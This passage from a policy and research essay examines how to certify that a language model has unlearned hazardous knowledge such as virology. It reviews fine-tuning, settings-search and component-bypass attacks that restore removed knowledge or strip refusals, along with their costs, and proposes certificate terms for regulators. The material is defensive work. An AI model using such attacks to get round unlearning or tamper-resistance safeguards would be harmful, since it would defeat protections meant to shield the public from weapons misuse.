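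Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied the same question in 2026 on GPT-2-style language models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Like Maiwald's team, they found that filtering does more damage to larger models. But Maiwald and colleagues report that, contrary to the GPT-2 result, an attacker needs a larger share of the original training tokens to restore the lost ability in larger protein models.

The figures in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also differ from those for proteins. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data of language models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on medical articles from PubMed until their loss on unseen articles matched that of an unfiltered model. The smallest filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens and the largest 0.10 million. The largest still needed about seven times as much computation as the smallest,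 because each token takes more computation in a larger model, but this took only about two seconds on one H100.

O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 3,000 times as many tokens. The models and subjects differed, but so did the definition of success. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is too little text to teach a model medicine. Much of the fall in loss probably came from learning how medical articles are written, which a model can do without being able to answer questions about their content. An estimate of the resources needed for recovery means little without the test that the recovered model has to pass.

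### Attackers who keep training and searching

Developers have to choose a defence before they release a model, but attackers can decide afterwards how long to train. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who takes only a few training steps. They applied six to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful requests and answers, in three passes and at three learning rates. These tests measured the loss of refusals rather than the recovery of unlearned knowledge.

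All 72 defended runs ended with a model more harmful than at release, with an average increase of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and an undefended one ended at 0.528.

Even a slight increase counts as being more harmful than at release, and the smallest was 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 in every attack. But the VAA model was also much less capable before the attacks, scoring 0.425 on general ability against 0.664 for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once and used a single dataset, so their results don't show whether VAA would hold up against a fourth pass or different data.

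Zloczower and colleagues credit earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues with overturning the published results of two defences, RepNoise and TAR, by changing small details such as the random seed, the training software or the data. Zloczower's team changed only how long the attacker trains, which requires no ingenuity.

An attacker can also search for better settings. The extended version of *TamperBench* runs nine attacks on 21 open models and tries 40 different settings for each pair, for a total of 7,560 trials. It counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general exam. Without this condition, one attack made an 8-billion-weight Qwen model more harmful but cut its exam score from 59% to 18%. Even with the condition, every model scored above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale under at least one attack. Like Zloczower's, these tests measured refusals rather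 than knowledge.

The same benchmark shows how much a certification result can depend on the attacker's budget. Against a LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence in that comparison ended at 0.82 or higher. A certificate based on the weak attack would have been accurate for that attack but would have given no assurance against anyone who trained for longer.

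The budget should also include the search for attack settings. If each trial cost as much as O'Brien and colleagues' $50 run, 40 trials would cost $2,000. Glarou and Jaggi used whichever learning rate and schedule reached the target with the fewest tokens, but their token counts cover only the successful run. An attacker who didn't know the right settings would need more tokens. Attackers can save money by testing settings on short runs, and once one of them publishes the settings or the restored weights, the others can skip the search. For an open-weight model, the budget should therefore reflect the best-equipped attacker who might share the result, not the typical one.

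### Where a cap could come from

A certificate doesn't have to cover attackers with unlimited budgets, because they have alternatives to attacking the released model. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test a defence against an attacker with one GPU and about 100 harmful examples. They argue that an attacker with far more resources could train or repurpose a different model, so protecting the released one would matter less.

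This is a good argument for some cap, but not for one that low. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 H100-hours for each model they trained, or about $62,000 at $4 an hour. Training a similar model from scratch would cost more than 1,000 times as much as the fine-tuning attack, so attackers with budgets between $50 and $62,000 would still gain a lot from the released model.

The natural cap on an attacker's budget is the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same combination of ability and knowledge. If an equally capable open model kept the hazardous knowledge, an attacker could download that one instead, so the cap could be much lower and unlearning this model would protect almost nobody. The cap could be very high for a model far ahead of every open alternative, because the attacker wants its reasoning ability as well as the missing knowledge. The cap therefore differs from model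 to model, and it can fall as soon as another developer releases new weights.

### Added cost over a never-trained model

An attacker with enough papers and GPU time can teach virology to a model that was never trained on it. A developer who certified that no attacker with $10 million could restore a model's virology would therefore almost certainly be wrong, however thorough the unlearning.

A claim about added cost can still be true. Let C(M, *s*) be the lowest cost of bringing a model M to a score *s* on the removed knowledge. The attacker's head start is

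C(never-trained model, *s*) − C(unlearned model, *s*)

An attacker's head start is the cost of teaching the hazardous knowledge to a model that never had it, minus the cost of restoring it in the unlearned model. If removal was complete, the head start should be about zero. The first cost can be measured on filtered models. Suppose a developer trained a protein model of 3 billion weights on everything and then made it unlearn viruses, and an attacker could restore its language modelling of viral proteins for $5. Maiwald and colleagues' lower figure for a filtered model is $47, so the leftover knowledge would have saved the attacker at least $42.

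The head start can also be negative. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, interrupts training on the filtered text every 50 steps to raise the model's loss on some of the removed medical documents. At 1.03 billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the target loss, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model raised the requirement only from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens.

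The 2.09 million tokens take about 38 seconds on an H100 and cost about four cents, so a certificate that gave only the twentyfold ratio would make the protection sound much stronger than it is at this scale. The ratio grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million weights. The advantage also depended on the test. On medical exam questions, the DETER model still scored lower than the filtered model at the end of a longer attack, but it scored about the same as a model whose developers had filtered individual medical tokens instead of whole documents.

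A negative head start means that a model learns the subject unusually slowly. This slowness is useful, but as Deeb and Roger warned, it isn't evidence of extra forgetting. Telling the two apart still requires held-out facts.

Auditors also can't observe C itself. For both the unlearned model and the baseline, the cheapest attack they find gives only an upper limit on the lowest cost, so the difference between the two limits could be larger or smaller than the true difference. As with prompts, the best available protection is to run the same search on both models.

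### Skill and falling prices

Limiting an attacker's compute is a poor substitute for limiting skill, because some attacks take insight and hardly any computation. Huang and colleagues add two components after a model's last layer. One blocks training on harmful examples but distorts the activations, and the other undoes the distortion so that the model runs as before. The team excludes attackers who remove or bypass the protected part, arguing that encryption or other hardening by the provider makes this much harder than ordinary fine-tuning. Without that hardening, an attacker who understood the design could discard both components and keep a working model, using almost no compute.

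Software and AI systems can supply some of the skill an attacker lacks. *TamperBench*, a public toolkit for testing defences, has a single script that runs its attacks and automatically searches for good settings, so a user no longer has to know which learning rate breaks which defence. Maiwald and colleagues used language models to help write and debug the code for their own study, and an attacker could get the same help. They also note that some people may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model. An AI agent that can run training code would let those people pay usage fees instead of learning how. None of these studies tested how much an agent could help a novice, so a certificate that relies on attackers being unskilled rests on an untested assumption.

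Falling prices weaken a certificate too. If the price of computation halved every two years, the $79 run would cost about $20 after four years, and a fixed budget in dollars would buy four times as many FLOPs. Stating the budget in FLOPs avoids that problem, but better training methods still let an attacker achieve the same result with less computation. Maiwald and colleagues say their estimate of under $100 for attacking O'Brien's models depends on current methods and prices, and a budget should carry a date for the same reason.

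### Whether anyone can prove a minimum cost

Every price so far is for an attack that somebody ran, and a cheaper one may exist. To certify a model against all methods within a budget, a developer would need to prove that no attack within that budget succeeds.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, prove a lower bound of this kind for a simplified attacker. Their method, BECON, reshapes a model's loss on harmful data so that training makes slow progress. It flattens the loss around the released weights, and it makes the curvature very uneven, so that no single learning rate suits every direction. Let *g* be the gap between the attacker's current loss and the lowest loss possible, and let κ be the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For all but very low learning rates, the gap after *t* steps is at least

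(1 − 1/κ)^(3*t*) × *g* at the start − a penalty

The penalty grows with the learning rate and with the steepness of the loss along the attacker's path. Even without the penalty, the guarantee weakens with more steps. If κ is 1,000, the first term falls to 5% of the original gap after 1,000 steps.

The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point and an attacker who uses plain gradient descent on all the data at once. A language model's loss isn't bowl-shaped, and attackers can choose optimisers that compensate for uneven curvature. Nguyen and colleagues use one in their own attacks, AdamW, which adapts the size of the update for each weight. They say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, and their tests support this. On a Llama-2 model, the share of harmful responses rose from 1% after five passes through the attack data to 27% after 20 and 50% after 50.

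Those figures concern refusals, but Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether unlearned knowledge returns. They made Zephyr unlearn hazardous biology with NPO, then fine-tuned it on samples from the forget set. With 60 samples, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose to 63% for NPO alone and to 36% for NPO with BECON. The difference is large, but 60 samples are far less data than O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens, and the Llama-2 results suggest that the protection would weaken under a longer attack.

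Another lower bound on the attacker's resources needs no assumptions about training. If the weights hold no information about a set of unguessable facts, the attacker must get the missing bits from somewhere else. But the whole answer key to WMDP's biology questions would fit into about 320 characters. The bound is valid but almost useless for estimating the minimum resources an attack needs, because it doesn't count the work of finding the right facts or the computation needed to use them.

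Cryptographers usually can't prove unconditionally that an attack requires some minimum amount of computation either. They assume that a well-studied mathematical problem is hard and prove that anyone who broke their system could also solve that problem. The assumption can turn out to be false, but it is precise, and many people have tried to refute it. The defences described here have no such proof, so confidence in them depends on which attacks researchers happened to try.

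Cryptographers can also add a margin of safety easily, because each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. The closest equivalent for Glarou and Jaggi is the strength of suppression during training, but raising it also damages the model's general performance. Much of what a developer removes from a language model also remains in published papers, whereas an eavesdropper who can't break a code usually can't find the message elsewhere.

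## Writing a certificate a regulator could defend

Nobody can prove that restoring a model's hazardous knowledge takes more than some minimum effort, but a developer can report how much a stated set of attackers recovered. A regulator who accepts such a report must be able to defend it against two objections. The developer may say the attackers were unrealistically strong, and after an incident the public may say they were far too weak. Both objections are easier to answer if the attackers resemble those in existing rules.

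### Attackers that regulators already assume

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, whose Llama models many unlearning studies attacked, isn't on the Commission's list.

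The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers who test a model to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks. The developer writes the risk scenario, so one who expects misuse by people with chat accounts would run a weaker test than one who expects misuse by a well-funded laboratory.

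The chapter is much more exact about hackers, defining a non-state outside threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. A regulator shouldn't copy that budget into a removal certificate, because $1 million buys about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs at the $3.30 per exaFLOP used earlier. That is more than ten times what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one of their models from scratch.

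Another EU figure helps determine when a person who modifies somebody else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. It isn't an attack budget, though it could be mistaken for one. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) sets the indicative threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOPs, or about $11 million of computing. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack used about one six-hundredth of the threshold for their models.

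Someone who restored a model's virology knowledge and republished the weights would normally fall far below this threshold. But the Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a $50 modification that restores virology knowledge might meet it. The Commission also reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the risk. This suggests that providers should foresee what smaller modifications can do, though the Commission doesn't say so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

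Privacy regulators have more experience with people who try to extract information. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so a developer may want to show that nobody can get personal data out of a model. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) tells national authorities assessing such claims to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time, available technology and any other information an attacker could obtain. The chance of extraction must be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. Authorities may expect tougher tests of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. The board also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

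The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes a *motivated intruder* as a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public documents, and makes enquiries. Organisations may ignore purely hypothetical risks, but for high-value data they should also consider intruders with stronger tools and resources. Hazardous knowledge is valuable to the people who would misuse it, so the ordinary intruder is probably too weak an attacker for a removal certificate. The ICO doesn't count a lucky guess as a disclosure. A baseline model never trained on the hazardous knowledge serves a similar purpose, because it lets evaluators discount answers that a model could guess. The guidance is under review because of a 2025 data law.

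*Common Criteria*, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards, expresses the attacker's capability as a score. Evaluators add points for the time an attack takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment, then certify resistance up to a given level. Fine-tuning a downloaded model would score low on such a scale because the attacker can use public tools and rented hardware and has unlimited opportunity. NIST, the US standards agency, is less exact in its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second draft, January 2025), where it asks developers to consider who might misuse a model and with what resources.

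None of these texts requires a developer to prove that a model has lost hazardous knowledge. The EDPB's test comes closest, but it concerns personal data. In the EU, a certificate wouldn't remove a model from the systemic-risk category, because the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to reclassify a model. It could still count as evidence that the developer had reduced the risk, a duty the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could then ask for evidence of removal if a developer's safety case relied on unlearning, but such a request wouldn't create a legal standard for removal.

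### What a certificate should contain

The following certificate is for a hypothetical open-weight model whose developer has made it unlearn hazardous virology. It uses the compute prices from the previous section.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Knowledge covered | 868 independent facts about dangerous viruses, not skills such as planning experiments |
| Model and access | One named version, with its weights open to everyone |
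| Attacker family | Shared prompts, edits to weights or activations, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and any two of these in sequence |
| Attack budget | 600 exaFLOPs in total (about $2,000), including failed trials, and at most 15 for one run |
| Side data | Three fifths of the facts for training, one fifth for choosing settings, and public biology papers that don't contain the held-out facts |
| Never-trained baseline | A twin model trained without virology, which faces the same attacks and the same search |
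| Tolerated recovery | At most 5 percentage points above the baseline on held-out facts, in both multiple-choice and written answers |
| Confidence | The upper end of the 95% range must be below 5 points for every attack |
| Search effort | 40 settings, and two specialists for 20 working days, after the same attacks have recovered facts deliberately hidden in a test model |
| Expiry | 12 months after issue |
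| Triggers for retesting | A stronger published attack on the same unlearning method, any change to the weights, new public data on the removed facts, or a serious incident |

Some of these entries restrict the claim in ways a casual reader might miss. The side-data entry excludes attackers who already have papers containing the held-out facts. Such attackers are realistic, but fine-tuning on those papers would teach the facts to the twin as well, so it can't show what the unlearned model retained. The certificate also doesn't cover a user who pastes a paper into the prompt and asks for help with it. Both cases would need a separate test of the model's usefulness for a dangerous task.

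The search-effort entry helps readers judge how much a failed attack shows. Under the safety code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so it is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't guarantee a thorough search. Testing the attacks on a model with hidden facts, as Deeb and Roger did, at least shows that the auditors can find knowledge that is there.

Existing guidance supports the last two entries. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign the EU code must review their safety procedures at least once a year, and sooner after serious incidents or material changes in risk. The ICO lists new attacks, newly released datasets, new recipients and changed purposes as reasons to reassess anonymised data. New recipients would matter for a closed model if its provider began to offer fine-tuning, which would give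 customers a new kind of access.

An expiry date gives less protection when the model is open. The regulator can stop the developer from distributing that version, but people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies. The budget in an open model's certificate should therefore allow for cheaper computing and better attacks for as long as people will use the model, not just until the certificate expires.

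### The numbers in the example

Suppose the auditor rotates the five parts of the dataset so that each fact is used once as a held-out question. After the strongest attack, the unlearned model answers 299 of the 868 held-out questions correctly (34.4%) and the twin answers 291 (33.5%), a difference of 0.9 points.

The 95% margin of error for one model's score can be as large as 8 points either way with 157 questions, but only about 3 with 868. The certificate depends on the difference between two scores, which would have a larger margin if the models answered separate sets of questions. Since both models answer the same questions, the auditor can compare them one question at a time. A question that both models answer correctly, or both answer wrongly, leaves the difference unchanged. If exactly one model is right on a share *D* of *n* questions, and the two scores are close, the margin for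 their difference is about

1.96 × √(*D*/*n*)

If *D* is 30%, the margin is 3.6 points for 868 questions. The true lead could be as high as about 4.6 points, just under the limit of 5, so the model passes this attack. With the same percentages on 157 questions, the margin would be 8.6 points and the true lead could be as high as 9.5, so the auditor couldn't issue the certificate.

A larger test also protects the developer. An unlearned model that retained nothing, and so had a true lead of zero, would still fail a single attack with 868 questions about 23% of the time because of sampling error. With 2,000 questions, it would fail about 2% of the time. A regulator who sets a strict limit without requiring enough questions will reject some good models.

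The auditor tests several attacks but doesn't need a wider margin for each one, because the model has to pass them all. The developer gets a wrong certificate only if every attack with a true lead above 5 points looks safe by chance, which happens at most about 2.5% of the time for any one attack. Repeating the whole audit does raise the risk. If the true lead were exactly 5 points under one attack, and the developer commissioned 20 audits with fresh questions, the model would have about a 40% chance of passing that attack at least once. The regulator should therefore register every audit before it starts and count the failures too.

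The limit applies to an average, which could hide a serious leak. Five percentage points on 868 questions is about 43 facts, which could include the most dangerous ones. The EDPB's requirement that the risk be insignificant for every person suggests checking those facts individually. Specialists could mark them in advance, and the auditor could test each one repeatedly by asking for written answers and set a separate limit for them.

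The attacks in this audit would cost about $20,000 in computing, because the auditor repeats the $2,000 search for each of five divisions of the data on each of two models. The twin would probably cost more, since training one would take about $62,000 for a model like that of O'Brien and colleagues, and far more for a frontier model. A developer without a matched twin could offer results from pairs of smaller models, but the certificate should describe these as weaker evidence.

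### Proofs that cover other attackers

A mathematical guarantee would spare auditors much of this work. Some unlearning methods have one, but its value depends on which attackers it covers. One common guarantee for deleting training records is called (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. It compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those records. For every set *T* of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *T*] + δ

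and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce each possible model with the same probability. Because this is hard to check for large networks, researchers often compare only the outputs on particular records, such as those in the forget set.

An attacker doesn't have to use those exact records. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, altered forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice and looked for versions that an unlearned image classifier still recognised but a retrained one did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they found such versions for more than 7% of the forgotten images. A certificate based on the original images could be correct and still miss all of these cases.

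Two models retrained from different random starting points would also disagree about some altered images, so the 7% matters only to the extent that it exceeds this ordinary disagreement. Hsu and colleagues also prove that disagreement near a forgotten image is inevitable under assumptions that include the models agreeing on no more than half of all possible inputs. Even then, the probability that the theorem guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), or about 3 in 100,000 when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

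Their results for noisy gradient descent, which has formal guarantees under suitable assumptions, show a similar mismatch. The resulting model's error rate on forgotten CIFAR-10 images was 10.7%, close to the retrained model's 9.5%. But an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data failed only 3.7% of the time on this model, compared with 22.5% on the retrained one. An auditor who checked only the error rate would have judged the two models nearly equivalent.

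Hsu and colleagues reduce the leftover recognition by also training the model to fail on altered versions of forgotten images. But protecting against larger alterations increases ε, which weakens the formal guarantee. Their experiments cover only image classifiers, but language models have a comparable weakness. Adding irrelevant Hindi text, without changing the questions, restored the biology score of a model unlearned with ELM.

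*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee for language models based on *marginal information*, which is what the forgotten text adds to the text the developer keeps. Suppose a model has learned from a *Washington Post* article and a *New York Times* article about the same event, and the developer has permission to use only the *Post* article. The method aims to remove the phrasing and content found only in the *Times* article and keep the facts that both report.

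To do this, it compares the model's average next-token probabilities on the retained text with those on the retained and forgotten text combined. It then trains the model to reduce the mutual information *I* between a token drawn from one of these two averages and the identity of the average it came from. For an attacker who sees one such token and has to guess its source, the accuracy is at most

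1 − H⁻¹(1 − *I*)

where H is the entropy of a biased coin in bits, and H⁻¹ gives the probability of the coin's less likely side. If *I* is 0.01 bits, no attacker can be right more than about 56% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. But this bound is for one token. One hundred independent tokens could together carry up to 1 bit, enough in principle to identify the source with certainty.

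Xu, Ni and colleagues prove a second bound for attackers who look for text that the model predicts with suspicious confidence. It limits the difference between the model's average loss on the forgotten text in its own context and in the context of retained text. The limit is

2√2 × √*I* / (γ(1 − α))

where α is the retained text's share of the total and γ is the lowest probability that the model gives to any token of the forgotten text in either context. With equal amounts of text, *I* at 0.01 bits and γ at 1%, the limit is about 47 nats per token. But if every token has a probability of at least 1%, its loss can't exceed 4.6 nats, so the theorem rules out nothing in this case. It becomes useful only when *I* is extremely small.

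Neither bound covers people who fine-tune the model or ask it for facts. The method is designed to keep facts that also appear in the retained text, so even if it worked perfectly, it would leave any virology found there in the model. This is a sensible aim for a copyright dispute, but it doesn't make the model safe when the concern is viruses.

### How cryptographers certify without a proof

Cryptographers rely on public algorithms, exact security targets and years of attempted attacks because they have no proof of the minimum work an attack requires. When NIST sought algorithms that could resist quantum computers, it defined its lowest security category by comparison with the work of finding a 128-bit key for AES, an established cipher, by brute force. A relative target stays useful longer than a dollar figure because cheaper computing makes both the attack and the AES key search easier.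 A removal certificate gets some of this benefit when it compares an unlearned model with one never trained on the hazardous material.

This arrangement faced a test on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal version of its Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack didn't break either standard. The panel expected the attack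 to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems. On 3 December, NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The exact parameters of the standards presumably helped, since the reviewers could ask whether the algorithm reached them. A regulator could similarly check whether a new attack fell within a removal certificate's attacker family and budget, and then run it on the certified model. A statement that the model had "forgotten virology" would give the regulator much less to check.

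There is less reason for such confidence in unlearning. Many cryptographers study the same few algorithms for years, whereas each unlearned model is new, and some of the most promising methods have faced no published attack by an outside team. A bank can switch to another algorithm if one is broken, but a developer can't replace the copies of an open model that other people hold. Encrypted messages have a similar problem, because an eavesdropper can record them now and decrypt them later. In both cases, that is a good reason to act before an attack is practical.

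### Three ways to choose the attacker family

A legislature could write the attacker family into the rule, for example LoRA and full fine-tuning on a published dataset with at most 10^19 FLOPs. Developers would know the test before they trained a model, and the same test would apply to every model. A court could check compliance without deciding how capable an attacker might be. The EU's compute thresholds are appealing for much the same reasons.

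This design works best for refusing certificates. If an attack that needs few resources recovers held-out facts far above the baseline, the claim of removal is false, and later discoveries about other attacks won't change that. A pass is much harder to defend, because developers can train their models to withstand the named attack. A pass against a weak attack may also not hold against a stronger one. In *TamperBench*, a refusal defence withstood a weak fine-tuning attack but not the full-strength one. Writing the attack family into statute would also make it slow to update, because each change would need an amendment. The Commission, by contrast, says its approach to modified models may change as technology and the market evolve.

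Alternatively, the law could set the procedure for choosing the attacker family. The developer and auditor would list who could plausibly get access, what those people could use instead of the model, and which known methods they would have the resources to use. The family would have to include all of those methods unless the developer and auditor explained an exclusion, and the auditor could add attacks. The EDPB, the ICO and the EU code all use versions of this approach.

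Its advantage is that one rule can cover very different products. A closed chat service would mainly face prompts, while an open model would also face fine-tuning and edits to its weights. A newly published attack could enter the next audit without a change in the law. But developers could make the audit easier by describing a weak attacker. Two certificates might be impossible to compare because they cover such different attackers, and a developer might learn only afterwards that the regulator disagreed with its choices. A shared scoring scale, like that of Common Criteria, would reduce these problems, as would a few presumptions, such as that anyone with the weights can fine-tune them.

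An exemption in the EU code shows how discretion could go wrong. Developers may skip independent external evaluation if their model is at least as safe as an approved reference model, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on some light-weight benchmarks. An unlearned model could meet this condition while its weights still held the hazardous knowledge. The code also requires that no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk. A regulator should treat reliance on unlearning as such a difference, unless the reference model relied on the same method and withstood the same attacks.

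The remaining design is a dated suite of attacks that a standards body revises, perhaps every year. Regulators could compare models tested under the same edition, and buyers could see when a certificate was old. The body could also pay for a search that no single auditor could afford and share the results. Developers would still train against the published attacks, so the body should keep some attacks private, as the UK AI Security Institute did in Che and colleagues' study. Secrecy creates a legal problem, though, because a developer whose model fails a private attack needs some way to challenge the result. A second laboratory could repeat the attack without revealing the details to the developer.

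| | Family fixed in the rule | Fixed procedure | Dated attack suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Train against the known test | Describe a weak attacker | Train against the public attacks, but not the private ones |
| Comparability | High | Low without a shared scale | High within one edition |
| Legal certainty | High | Low at first, higher as decisions accumulate | High for public attacks, lower for private ones |
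| Obsolescence | Fast, and slow to correct | Slow if auditors follow new research | Limited by how often the body revises it |

A suite becomes outdated between editions, and it could fall far behind if the body maintaining it has too little money or too many industry members. The suite may also favour attacks that work on many models over one that exploits a particular unlearning method. The strongest results often came from attacks that researchers had adapted, such as the modified prompt optimiser that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU, and an annual list cannot anticipate all of these.

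The most defensible arrangement would combine the designs. The law would set the procedure and require the developer to provide evidence, and the current attack suite would be the minimum family for each level of access. If any attack in the suite succeeded, the model would get no certificate. Otherwise, auditors would have a fixed amount of time to design attacks on its particular unlearning method, with the never-trained baseline as a control. The regulator would publish the family, the budget and the search effort with the result. If a new attack outside those terms later succeeded, the original certificate would still be accurate, but the regulator would have to suspend its use as evidence of safety until the auditors retested the model.
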